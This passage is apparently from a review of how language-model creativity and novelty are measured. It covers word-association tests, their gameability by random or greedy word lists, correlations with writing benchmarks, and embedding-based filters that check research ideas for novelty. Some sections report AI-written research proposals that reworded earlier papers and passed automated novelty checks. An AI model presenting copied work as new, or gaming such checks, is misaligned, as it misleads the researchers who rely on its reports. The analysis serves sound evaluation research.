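The result with random nouns is the stronger of the two. The normal instructions already ask for words that are as different as possible, so following them already means aiming for a high score. The new prompt also left out the rules, including the ban on specialised vocabulary, and the checking program accepted any single common noun in WordNet. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from looser rules rather than knowledge of the test.

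The random lists had the same advantage, because WordNet contains many nouns that few people would think of. When Nakajima and colleagues scored 500 random lists with GloVe for a related test, they had to discard 12 because GloVe had vectors for fewer than seven of the words. A fairer baseline would draw only from common nouns, though it would probably still score well because of the geometry of the embedding space.

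### Why unrelated words are easy to find

The GloVe vectors in this test have 300 numbers each. Two random directions in 300 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√300, or 0.058. Seven random directions would therefore nearly always score within three points of 100, well above the average person's score.

Real word vectors share a common component, which brings them somewhat closer together than random directions, and the vectors of related words are closer still. But most pairs of nouns in a dictionary are barely related, so a random draw will rarely include a pair like bag and shoes.

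People find the task harder because they don't draw words at random. One word brings related words to mind, which they have to suppress or search beyond. Olson and colleagues base the test on this difficulty, reasoning that a high score should indicate either a memory that links remote ideas easily or good control over obvious associations. A random number generator has no associations to suppress, so it gets a high score without either ability.

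The geometry also leaves little room to raise the score once the words are unrelated, and an inspired set of unrelated words scores about the same as an arbitrary one.

### A greedy algorithm

A program that uses the distances between words can do better than chance. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts with a random noun. It then repeatedly adds the noun in its vocabulary with the highest average distance to the words already chosen, until the list is complete. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never changes earlier choices.

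The seven words in the table above are enough to show how it works. Suppose the program starts with "bag" and needs four words.

1. The word farthest from "bag" is "feast", at 85, so the program adds it.
2. "Office" is 81 from "bag" and 92 from "feast", an average of 86.5. The next best is "bee", with an average of 77, so the program adds "office".
3. "Bee" is 77, 77 and 90 from the three chosen words, an average of 81.3. "Tree" averages 74.7, "burger" 73.7 and "shoes" 72.7, so the program adds "bee".

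The four words have a mean distance of 83.7, compared with 78 for all seven. The method does not guarantee the best list. "Bee", "feast", "office" and "shoes" would have scored 85.5, but starting with "bag" ruled that list out.

A poor starting word matters much less when the program has a vocabulary of about 42,000 nouns. Schapiro and colleagues ran it from 120 random starting words, and its lists averaged 94.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The 55 language models averaged 81.1, 13 points lower on the same scale, and people averaged 78.4. The human score uses GloVe alone, while the other two are averages over three embedding models, so the small difference between people and models means little.

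Unlike people and language models, the program can look up the distances between words before it chooses. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues argue that doing well is not trivial for a language model, because it has no direct access to the distances that determine its score. That is a fair reply to comparisons with the greedy algorithm, but not to comparisons with the random lists, which use no information about distances.

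### Rare words

Rare words can also raise the score, at least with GloVe. GloVe learns a rare word's vector from few examples, so the vector is less reliable, and the errors tend to make the word look unrelated to everything.

As a simplified example, suppose two related words have a cosine of 0.5, for a distance of 50. If one of them is rare, and its vector contains an error that is as long as the correct vector and perpendicular to both words, the cosine falls to 0.5/√2, or 0.35. The distance rises to 65, even though the words' meanings have not changed. If both words are rare and have separate errors of this size, the cosine falls to 0.25 and the distance rises to 75.

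Chen and Ding measured rarity by surprisal, the negative logarithm of how often a word occurs. Lists with higher surprisal scored higher, both for people and for random nouns. When Chen and Ding adjusted for surprisal, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still outperformed the average person, but GPT-4 lost much of its lead, so part of its score of 89.1 came from using rarer words.

Sentence-BERT reduces this problem by breaking unfamiliar words into smaller pieces that are common in its training data. Nakajima and colleagues found that scores rose less steeply with surprisal under Sentence-BERT than under GloVe at every temperature. The two methods still ranked models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Random nouns also scored higher than every model family under Sentence-BERT, so rare words explain only part of their high scores.

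### Can the test be valid for people but not for machines?

A defender of the test can accept all of this and reply that Olson and colleagues designed it for people who follow the instructions in good faith, and that such people don't sample WordNet or run a greedy algorithm. Schapiro and colleagues compare the test to the digit span test, which asks people to repeat a string of numbers. Digit span is a reasonable part of a human intelligence test, but it would be pointless for a computer, whose intelligence is not limited by that kind of memory. They argue that researchers have to validate a test separately in each population by showing that scores predict creative achievement within it.

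The principle is sound, and Olson and colleagues have data on the part about people. After the test they asked students what strategy they had used, and two raters picked out those who seemed to have followed the instructions without any special strategy. In this group the score correlated at 0.50 with originality on the uses task, compared with 0.32 among all the students. The defence predicts this difference, but the group was small and the margins of error overlap.

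The same data show that researchers cannot take compliance for granted. Only 57 of the 141 students passed the screening, though they were volunteers with nothing to gain from a high score. This does not mean that most of the students cheated, because the raters excluded people readily and some of the strategies, such as naming nearby objects, lower the score. Olson and colleagues warn that people can change their scores by deliberately choosing rare words or using letter-based strategies such as rhyming. They hoped that the short time limit would discourage this. Another study, *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, told participants not to consult "a dictionary or any other source".

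As with the uses task, the defence fails when people have a reason to score well. The paper that introduced the test prints the list that scored 95, and anyone who memorises those seven words will outscore more than 95% of the people in the large sample. Olson and colleagues also offer an online version that reports the score immediately, so a person could try lists until one scored well.

Language models may have already seen the test in their training data. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues could not rule this out, because most companies don't disclose what they train on. Models also repeat themselves far more than people do. GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in over 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4%. In Schapiro and colleagues' tests, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, used only 13 different words in 40 lists of ten, and still averaged 84.0 with GloVe,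 above the human average. Forty nearly identical lists from one model are much weaker evidence of ability than lists from 40 different people.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reply that GPT-4 does not depend on a stock list. At higher temperatures it repeated itself less and scored higher, reaching an average of 85.6. But raising the temperature also makes the model's choices more random, and random nouns score very well. Higher temperatures also do not raise scores for every model. Chen and Ding found that they helped every model tested except GPT-4, and Nakajima and colleagues found that they raised scores in some model families and lowered them in others.

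All of this counts against using the test to claim that a model is more or less creative than a person. A model and a person can reach the same score in different ways, and the score doesn't show which way the model used. Researchers still use the test to compare models with one another. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), for example, includes it among its tests for models trained to make creative associations. The random lists are weaker evidence against this use. They show that a high score doesn't require creativity, but models that score higher could still write better stories, and only comparing the scores with the models' writing can establish whether they do.

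## What word-test scores predict about language models

Random nouns score so well on the unrelated-words test because it doesn't check relevance. Nakajima and colleagues tried to fix this with the Conditional Divergent Association Task, in which the test-taker lists ten nouns that all relate to a cue word but differ from one another as much as possible. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, gave fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship and inclusion.

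### Adding a cue word

The program takes the first seven valid nouns and computes two averages from their Sentence-BERT vectors, where c is the cue and v and w are nouns from the list:

novelty = average of 100 × (1 − cos(v, w)) over all pairs of nouns

appropriateness = average of 100 × (1 + cos(c, w)) over all nouns

Novelty is the same score as before. Appropriateness is 100 for a noun whose embedding is at right angles to the cue's, and would be 200 for the cue itself.

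Nakajima and colleagues chose 539 common nouns as cues and asked 15 models for one list per cue at each temperature. A model's final score is its average novelty, and appropriateness is only a pass-or-fail requirement. They compared the appropriateness of each model's lists with that of 500 lists of random nouns using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. A model passes if its average appropriateness is higher than that of the random lists and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. All 15 models passed at every temperature.

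Smaller, cheaper models often scored highest, while larger ones gave less novel responses that stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training large models to be helpful and safe also makes them more predictable.

Geometry may explain part of the pattern. If every noun has a cosine of a with the cue and the nouns are otherwise unrelated, any two of them have a cosine of a² with each other. Novelty is then 100 × (1 − a²), so choosing nouns closer to the cue lowers it. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave the task to more than 50 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 133 for appropriateness and 73 for novelty, and GPT-5 nano averaged 148 and 63. The formula predicts a 12-point fall in novelty from that difference in appropriateness alone, and the actual fall was 10. Because relevance doesn't affect a model's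 rank once it passes the gate, the ranking favours models that follow the cue loosely.

The advantage of small models was also less clear in this larger group. GPT-5 scored 69.8, the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 68.0, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, scored 63.1.

### Gaming the relevance check

With hundreds of lists on each side, Welch's test can detect very small differences, so a lead in relevance of about 0.2 standard deviations over the random lists would be enough to pass. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the smallest lead at the middle temperature, was about 2.5 standard deviations ahead. A list with one noun as relevant as Gemini's and six random ones would keep about a seventh of that lead, or 0.35 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, a model could pass the gate and score nearly as high on novelty as random nouns by answering every cue with one related noun and six random ones.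 Nakajima and colleagues chose a strict threshold partly to reduce the risk of gaming, and acknowledge that nobody has settled how much relevance to require.

Checking each word separately makes a test harder to game. In May 2026 Schapiro and colleagues proposed a test with four cue words, in which an answer counts only if it is closer to at least one cue than 90% of random nouns are. That would remove most of the six random nouns. But about a tenth of all nouns pass such a check by design, so the greedy algorithm could still pick distant words from roughly 4,200 of the 42,000 nouns it searched.

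Both tests also use an embedding to determine relevance, and embeddings tend to place opposites close together. "Fragmentation" has the same cosine similarity to "unity" whether it is a clever answer or merely an antonym.

Relevance can also be tested by whether another model can use the output. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* trains models on a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model is given two groups of words and produces a one-word clue that should point to several words in one group. A second model is given the words mixed together and guesses which ones the clue refers to. The reward rises with the share of target words the guesser finds and falls with the share of wrong ones. A random clue would usually earn little because it wouldn't help the guesser, but a model in training might still learn to exploit patterns in the guesser's choices. The gains were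 modest. The largest of three models improved on eight of ten creativity benchmarks, while the two smaller ones became better at reasoning and less creative.

### Seven benchmarks and two more tests

To find out whether models with higher scores do better creative work, Schapiro and colleagues compared the scores of 55 models with their results on other benchmarks. They have since revised the paper, changing its title and several of its conclusions. The newest version uses seven benchmarks that cover four kinds of creative work:

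- **Creative writing.** In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to writing prompts. In EQ-Bench, Claude Sonnet compares pieces of writing. In Mazur's benchmark, several models grade short stories that must include given elements.
- **Output diversity.** Hivemind and NoveltyBench put the same open-ended question to a model repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary.
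- **Combinatorial creativity.** Kombine tests how well models combine existing ideas into new ones.
- **Scientific ideation.** In LiveIdeaBench, a model proposes a research idea from a keyword, and other models grade it.

Besides the two versions of the unrelated-words test, they examined the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE), which Qiu and Hu (2025) introduced in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*. The model gives three associations for a seed word such as "rock", and each begins a chain of 20 words in which every word should relate only to the one before it. The program computes each word's average distance from all the earlier words in its chain, then averages these values over the chain, the three chains and 110 seeds. Greater distances give a higher score, but the formula does not check that neighbouring words are related, so a chain of random nouns should also score well.

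Across 30 models, PACE rankings correlated at 0.739 with Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking and at 0.660 with its overall ranking. Qiu and Hu took the gap as evidence that PACE captures creativity better than general performance. But the gap is small for a sample of only 30 models, and the two Arena rankings are almost identical, correlating at 0.98 in Schapiro and colleagues' data.

They also included the Remote Associates Test, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. The test-taker sees three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and has to find one that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Answers are right or wrong, so noise cannot raise the score, though the published answers may have been in a model's training data.

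### Validity and specificity

Models that are better at most things also tend to write better, so a test could predict writing quality just by measuring general ability. Schapiro and colleagues therefore report two numbers for each pair of test and benchmark. Validity is the ordinary correlation between test scores and benchmark results. Specificity is the correlation between test scores and what is left of the benchmark results after subtracting the result predicted from each model's general capability.

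Let v be the test's validity, R the correlation between the benchmark and its predicted values, and a the correlation between the test and those predicted values. Then

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

Suppose two tests both have a validity of 0.6 on a benchmark where R is 0.8. The first correlates at 0.75 with the predicted values, so its specificity is (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0, and it adds nothing to what general capability predicts. The second correlates with them at 0.3, so its specificity is (0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.6.

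The three correlations also have to be consistent with one another. A test cannot match a benchmark almost perfectly and be unrelated to capability if the benchmark itself closely follows capability. Schapiro and colleagues show that a can differ from vR by at most √((1 − R²)(1 − v²)), and substituting this into the formula gives an upper limit:

|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

For Arena's writing ratings, R is 0.87 in the newest version, so even a perfectly valid test could have a specificity of only √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49. This limit matters only for tests with very high validity. It is 0.96 at a validity of 0.71, and 1 at a validity of 0.49, because a test with a validity of 0.49 could in principle measure exactly the part of writing ability that general capability doesn't predict. The limit therefore mostly doesn't explain the low specificity of existing tests.

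### The most gameable test predicts writing best

Each cell gives validity followed by specificity. The number of models applies to validity, and specificity often rests on fewer.

| Benchmark | Models | Unrelated words | With a cue word | PACE | Remote Associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena writing | 54 | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.62, 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 35 | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.30 | 0.44, 0.08 |
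| Mazur writing | 21 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.76, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.28 |
| Hivemind | 25 | 0.30, −0.01 | 0.25, 0.31 | −0.05, 0.07 | −0.24, −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench | 27 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.17 | −0.02, −0.01 |
| Kombine | 20 | 0.69, 0.32 | −0.06, −0.26 | 0.70, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 28 | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.05, −0.04 | about 0.4, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.07 |

The original unrelated-words test was the only one that predicted all three writing benchmarks and remained statistically significant on all three after the control. The cued version fits the definition of creativity better but predicted almost nothing about writing. Its score doesn't measure how relevant the answers are, and models that drift from the cue are not obviously better writers. The Remote Associates Test, the hardest of the four to game with noise, had no significant specificity on any benchmark, so it mostly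 reflected general capability.

The writing results depend on the capability controls and the benchmark. The newest version controls for general capability using only MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, while the May version also controlled for Arena's overall rating. With both controls, the word test's specificity was 0.41 on EQ-Bench and 0.49 on Mazur's benchmark, but 0.05 on Arena. PACE's specificity fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 on the three, and Schapiro and colleagues called PACE mostly a proxy for capability.

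Neither control is clearly right. Arena's overall rating includes votes on writing, so controlling for it may also remove some of the creativity the tests are meant to predict. An exam leaves out much of what makes a model generally good, such as following instructions well. The word test's results on EQ-Bench and Mazur's benchmark are more convincing because they held up under both controls, but language models judge the writing on those two benchmarks. On Arena, where people judge, the result depends on the control.

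The figures also combine scores from three embedding models. With GloVe alone, the model the original test uses, the word test's specificity was significant only on Mazur's benchmark.

### One good list, repeated

Schapiro and colleagues found that scores on the same test barely predicted whether a model varies its answers. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, used "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists, and in all 40 when the temperature rose to 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, included "justice" in all 120 of its lists. Command R+, an older model from Cohere, ranked 14th but used 351 different words in its 40 lists at the lowest temperature, compared with GPT-5.4's 98.

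The program scores each list separately and then averages the scores, so a model that gives the same high-scoring list 40 times is not penalized for repetition. The test measures only how far apart the words are within one answer. *CreativityPrism* nonetheless classes it as a measure of diversity, which it defines as how widely a model explores valid answers across generations. The difference matters for a model that people will ask the same question many times.

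Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to raise scores on average while reducing the variety of words a model uses across lists. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after it. The mean score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words in 40 lists fell from an average of 296 to 97. The most repeated word appeared in about 6 of the 40 lists before tuning and 33 after. Mistral 7B's tuned version used only 15 different words and put "apple" in every list, yet its score rose from 77.2 to 81.2. Qwen2.5 7B, however, lost both variety and points.

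Fukuda, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Japanese Creativity Benchmarks and Applying them to Enhance LLM Creativity*, found a similar split when they trained models on the word-test score itself. Two training methods both raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model called Swallow, but one reduced the variety of its words and the other increased it. The first method used 131,072 lists generated by the model and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring lists to the lowest-scoring ones. The stronger of two versions of this method raised the mean distance from 0.524 to 0.594, above the 0.555 for random words. The number of different words in the model's valid answers fell from 8,026 to 5,689, even though it produced more valid answers. The second method trained the same model to imitate high-scoring lists of random words. This raised the score only to 0.538 but more than doubled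 the number of different words, to 17,614.

The repetition matters for brainstorming, or when thousands of people ask the same model for ideas, though it may not matter to a user who wants one good story. In the May version of Schapiro and colleagues' paper, newer models had better writing scores but less varied answers, with diversity falling by 0.47 standard deviations per year.

### How a gameable test can still predict

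The correlations describe only models that responded to the test's instructions, without drawing nouns at random from a dictionary or looking up the distances. Among such models, a higher word-test score may reflect a larger vocabulary or a better ability to avoid the first association, either of which could help with writing. Both scores could also rise because newer models are better trained, which an exam score only partly captures. The correlations cannot separate these explanations.

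One gamed entry could greatly weaken the correlation between word-test and writing scores. Suppose somebody added a 55th program to the Arena comparison, and it scored four standard deviations above the average on the word test and four below it on writing. The correlation would drop from 0.49 to about 0.15. The word test would no longer be a useful guide to writing scores across the group, even though it would still rank the original 54 models exactly as before.

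Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *CreativityNeuro*, which describes an experiment that deliberately raised the scores. They modified six openly available models in two ways. The first, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to a model's internal signals while it writes. They built that vector by comparing lists that scored high on the word test with lists that scored low. The second, their own method, strengthens the weights that matter more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise". It finds those weights without test scores, although they used the scores to choose its settings.

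Both methods raised the models' word-test scores to about the 94th percentile of human scores, compared with the 88th for prompting. Schapiro, Park and colleagues then had 720 people rate the models' uses for everyday objects and their ideas for game show challenges. People rated responses from the models with altered weights as more original on both tasks, by an average of 0.36 and 0.40 standard deviations, but found the uses less useful. Activation steering brought no reliable improvement on these tasks, even though it had raised word-test scores by about as much.

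It is unclear whether activation steering failed because it was built from test scores, which would make it a case of Goodhart's law. The methods differ in other ways too, and a version of activation steering built from prompts alone did no better than ordinary prompting, even on the word test.

### What the small samples leave open

Many of these correlations come from only 20 to 30 models. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.82. The word test's correlation of 0.06 with NoveltyBench has an interval of about −0.33 to 0.43, so a moderate relationship with diversity is still possible. These intervals assume the models are independent, but many are versions of one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

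The Hivemind scores are also imprecise. Schapiro and colleagues had to estimate them from published percentages, with a possible error of up to 0.05, and the models' scores range only from 0.11 to 0.23. Their main table also contains 84 correlations, of which about four would look significant by chance even if no test predicted anything. The strongest writing results are too large to be due to chance, but isolated weaker ones may be.

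The paper's revisions show how easily such findings change. In May, Schapiro and colleagues named the version of the test with a cue as the best predictor of diversity, largely because of its 0.63 correlation with NoveltyBench. That correlation was not statistically significant, so it must have come from ten models or fewer. With 27 models it is 0.25, and the newest version of the paper concludes that no test predicts diversity.

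The May version also reported that the test with four cue words predicted scientific ideation, with a validity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.50. The newest version omits that test, and none of its four tests remained significantly related to scientific ideation after controlling for general capability.

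## Scoring research ideas by their distance from earlier papers

Scores on word tests hardly predict how good a model's research ideas are, so judging whether an idea is new requires comparing the idea itself with earlier work. Because language models can propose thousands of ideas a day, far more than experts can check, many idea-generating systems use embedding distance to find the ones that aren't new.

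### From the nearest papers to a score

The program embeds the idea's title and description, retrieves the earlier papers with the most similar embeddings, and converts the similarities into a score. *MindFlow* (2026), which describes one idea-generating system, still reports novelty as distance from a set of reference texts. *LigBench* (2026) gives the closest paper extra weight, on the reasoning that one close precedent is enough to make an idea unoriginal:

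weighted similarity = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

The novelty score then falls as this number rises.

Suppose an idea has cosine similarities of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.65 to the three retrieved papers. Its distance to the nearest paper is 0.26, and its weighted similarity is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.724. A filter that rejects any idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier paper would keep this one.

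The filter may have let through a copy, since describing a known method in unfamiliar vocabulary could lower its similarity from 0.9 to 0.74. It would also discard a new solution to a well-studied problem if the field's standard vocabulary gave it a similarity of 0.84 to a paper with a quite different method. Raising the threshold saves more new ideas but lets through more copies.

### Duplicates among generated ideas

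The same calculation can remove repeats from a batch of ideas, and systems that search for computer programs use similar filters. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this before reasoning models existed. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. They listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and asked the model not to repeat them. They then embedded the ideas with MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as generation went on.

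The filter's design probably exaggerates the repetition. The last idea was compared with 3,999 earlier ones, and matches can form chains. If idea B has a similarity of 0.82 to both A and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.70, the filter counts B and C as duplicates even though A and C alone would count as different. Si and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold by inspecting pairs of ideas, which is sensible because the same cosine similarity corresponds to different degrees of resemblance in different models. But they had no set of 4,000 human ideas for comparison.

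Other evidence suggests that the repetition was real. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, generated proposals with the same code and found that the embeddings of the proposals' titles were about three quarters as spread out as those of human paper titles. Newer models may be less repetitive. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found that hypotheses from ordinary chat models clustered together, while those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as varied as human authors' hypotheses.

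### Reworded papers in AI-written proposals

Si and colleagues also had 79 researchers review ideas without knowing who had written them, and the reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that reviewers might miss copying if nobody told them to look for it.

Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 AI-written documents and told them to presume plagiarism and search for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers piece by piece, and a 4 meant much of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the source papers to check these claims. Those researchers confirmed seven scores of 5 and five of 4, or 24% of the documents.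 The figure was 36% when it included claims that went unchecked because the researchers could not be reached.

One of the published examples proposed a "resonance graph" to measure a model's uncertainty. An earlier paper had used the same structure and called it a weighted adjacency matrix. The rest of the method also matched, and the earlier paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs.

The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have led them to overestimate it. In four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. But readers can compare the documents, and the ones that scored 5 had already passed an automated novelty check.

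That check used keyword searches and a language model instead of embedding distance. To find its weak point, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised the copying in about 89% of cases when given the source paper, but Claude caught only 51% and GPT-4o 69% when they had to search for it. On a sample of 36, the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none. OpenScholar, a literature search system that combines keyword searches with embeddings of 237 million passages, also caught none. The main difficulty was therefore finding the source paper. However, these figures cover only copied proposals, so a detector that flagged every proposal would have scored 100%.

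### Which copies an embedding can find

When the collection is small, an embedding search can usually find the source of an idea that has only been reworded. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce unoriginal versions of published ideas by rewording them, keeping only part of them, or adding a small extension or a second idea. An ordinary embedding model ranked the source among the five nearest ideas for 98% of the reworded versions and 93% of the partial ones, but only 34% of those with additions. The researchers count all three kinds as unoriginal, which is debatable for the last, because combining known ideas is a common way to make a new one.

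*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) avoids the difficulty of deciding how novel real papers are. It changes the set of earlier papers and tests whether the novelty score moves in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of a paper to the set should lower that paper's score.

They tested ten systems on papers from ten areas of AI research. The table compares distance to the nearest paper with three systems that use language models. NovaScore checks a paper claim by claim, The AI Scientist's check uses retrieved abstracts, and RAG-Novelty rates a paper after retrieving similar ones. Each cell gives the percentage of papers for which the score moved in the right direction, and an unchanged score counts as a failure.

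| Change to the earlier papers | Correct direction | Nearest paper | NovaScore | AI Scientist | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | down | 100 | 73 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a reworded copy | down | 99 | 49 | 73 | 26 |
| Scatter a quarter of the claims among other papers | down | 66 | 43 | 50 | 24 |
| Use papers from a distant field | up | 100 | 46 | 89 | 29 |
| Remove the papers it cites | up | 59 | 38 | 64 | 23 |

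Simple distance outperformed the language-model systems on copies and on changes of field. But the reworded copies were easier to detect than the resonance graph, because the rewriting instructions allowed technical names to stay.

Distance did much worse on real disputes about novelty. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, cited an earlier paper as evidence against a submission's novelty. Adding the cited paper to the comparison set lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was closer, so the score did not change. The cited paper was typically the eighth closest, so an average over the 20 nearest papers would have included it in more than half of the cases.

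### Crowded fields and sparse fields

Distance can also make new work look derivative because papers lie closer together in some fields than in others. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (Wang, Cui and Jiang, 2025) measured each paper's average distance to its five closest predecessors. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance scored 0.856 in computer science and 0.699 in medicine, but 0.362 with the fields mixed. Some well-known computer science papers were farther from their neighbours than new medical papers were from theirs.

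Wang and colleagues correct for this by comparing an idea with its own neighbourhood:

1. Find the idea's 100 nearest papers.
2. Calculate the idea's average distance to its 50 nearest papers.
3. Do the same for each of the 100 neighbours.
4. The score is the percentage of neighbours whose average is no larger than the idea's.

This raised the AUROC for the mixed fields to 0.795. But the test's "novel" examples were recent papers from leading venues, and its "non-novel" examples were famous older papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Famous papers attract many imitators, which sit close to them in embedding space, while new papers have had no time to attract any. The test therefore shows that the score detects crowded topics, but not that it detects originality.

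Wang and colleagues suggest using their score as a reward for training models to generate ideas. But a paragraph of gibberish would get the maximum score of 100 if it were farther from its nearest papers than those papers are from their own nearest neighbors.

Some systems already revise their ideas to increase distance. According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, the 2024 system SciMON rewrites a hypothesis until its similarity to earlier papers falls below a threshold. Finding a better idea would lower the similarity enough, but renaming the parts of an old one might too.

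### Agreement with experts

The evidence that distance tracks expert opinion is weak and inconsistent. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports correlations with expert novelty scores of 0.16 to 0.33 for three embedding models. Liu and Zhai found almost no correlation (0.06 and −0.03) for nearest-paper distance on ICLR papers whose reviewers had agreed that novelty was high or low. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), papers that experts recommended had a mean distance-based score of 0.138, compared with 0.135 for similar papers, a difference of only about 0.03 standard deviations.

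Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. RAG-Novelty, which mostly failed to detect an exact copy, correlated at 0.69 with the ICLR reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai gave it the wrong retrieved papers, the correlation barely changed. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers, which suggests that the program's scores and the reviewers' ratings both partly reflected quality.

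In the largest comparison, Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists who assessed AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. On 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, semantic distance identified the one that the scientist considered more novel about as often as chance would. Language models that scored each hypothesis separately did no better. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, but this was true of both hypotheses in each pair.

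Distance was more informative when measured from authors' own published hypotheses. They gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses with closer embeddings. Novelty relative to one's own work is a narrow kind, but the result suggests that some of the failure comes from comparing ideas with the wrong texts.

### Distance as a first filter

Comparing vectors takes little enough compute to search millions of papers, which is more than a language model could read for every idea. Systems therefore usually retrieve candidates by distance and have a language model compare the idea with each of them. The system in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) retrieves 100 papers by embedding, keeps the ten most relevant, and has a model judge the idea against those.

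A language-model judge helps only if it is given the right papers. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested several methods on equal numbers of novel and unoriginal ideas. A similarity threshold was right 49% of the time in marketing and 61% in language research. Ordinary retrieval followed by a language-model judge was right 73% of the time in marketing, but still only 61% in language research. After they trained the retriever to match ideas instead of wording, accuracy was about 75% in both fields.

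Language models used as judges also make errors. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they strongly preferred machine-written research questions to ones taken from real papers, while experts had the opposite preference.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured how often novelty checks caught copied ideas and how often they wrongly rejected new ones. For the copies, they disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways, making 380 proposals. For the new ideas, they collected 400 AI-generated ideas that contained something absent from earlier papers but present in later ones. All the checks below retrieved papers by embedding and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

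| Check | Disguised papers caught, of 380 | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 52% |
| Judge reading the eight nearest abstracts | 373 | 11.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% |

The two checks that caught every copy also rejected more than half of the new ideas. CoI-Agent (another idea-generating system) and ClaimNov (the researchers' own method) avoided this. ClaimNov splits a proposal into claims, retrieves similar claims from earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. These ratings show which parts are old before the judge assesses the whole proposal.

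These results make detection look easier than it is in practice. Each disguised paper's source was in a set of at most 20 papers, so the checks mostly avoided having to search for it, which is where Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed. The judgments of which ideas had appeared in later papers also came from a language model.

Another test by Liu, Zhao and colleagues shows why embedding distance should not be the only way to find earlier papers that a proposal may have borrowed from. They inserted one earlier paper's contribution into each of 100 new proposals. The embedding ranked the right paper first in 7 cases, while a standard word-matching search did so in 74. The test put the embedding at a disadvantage, because they deliberately chose papers that were not the closest to begin with. Even so, an embedding of a whole proposal can miss a borrowed part that word matching would find. A first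 filter is safer if it combines both kinds of search and passes a long list of candidate papers to a later step, where the decision to reject an idea is made.

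## Searching for new behaviour in a robot maze

A novelty filter applies distance to finished ideas, while evolutionary search can use it earlier, to decide which unfinished candidates to build on. An evolutionary program keeps a population of candidates, copies some of them with small random changes, tests the copies and repeats. It usually copies the candidates that come closest to a goal. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed ignoring the goal and copying the candidates that behave least like anything seen before.

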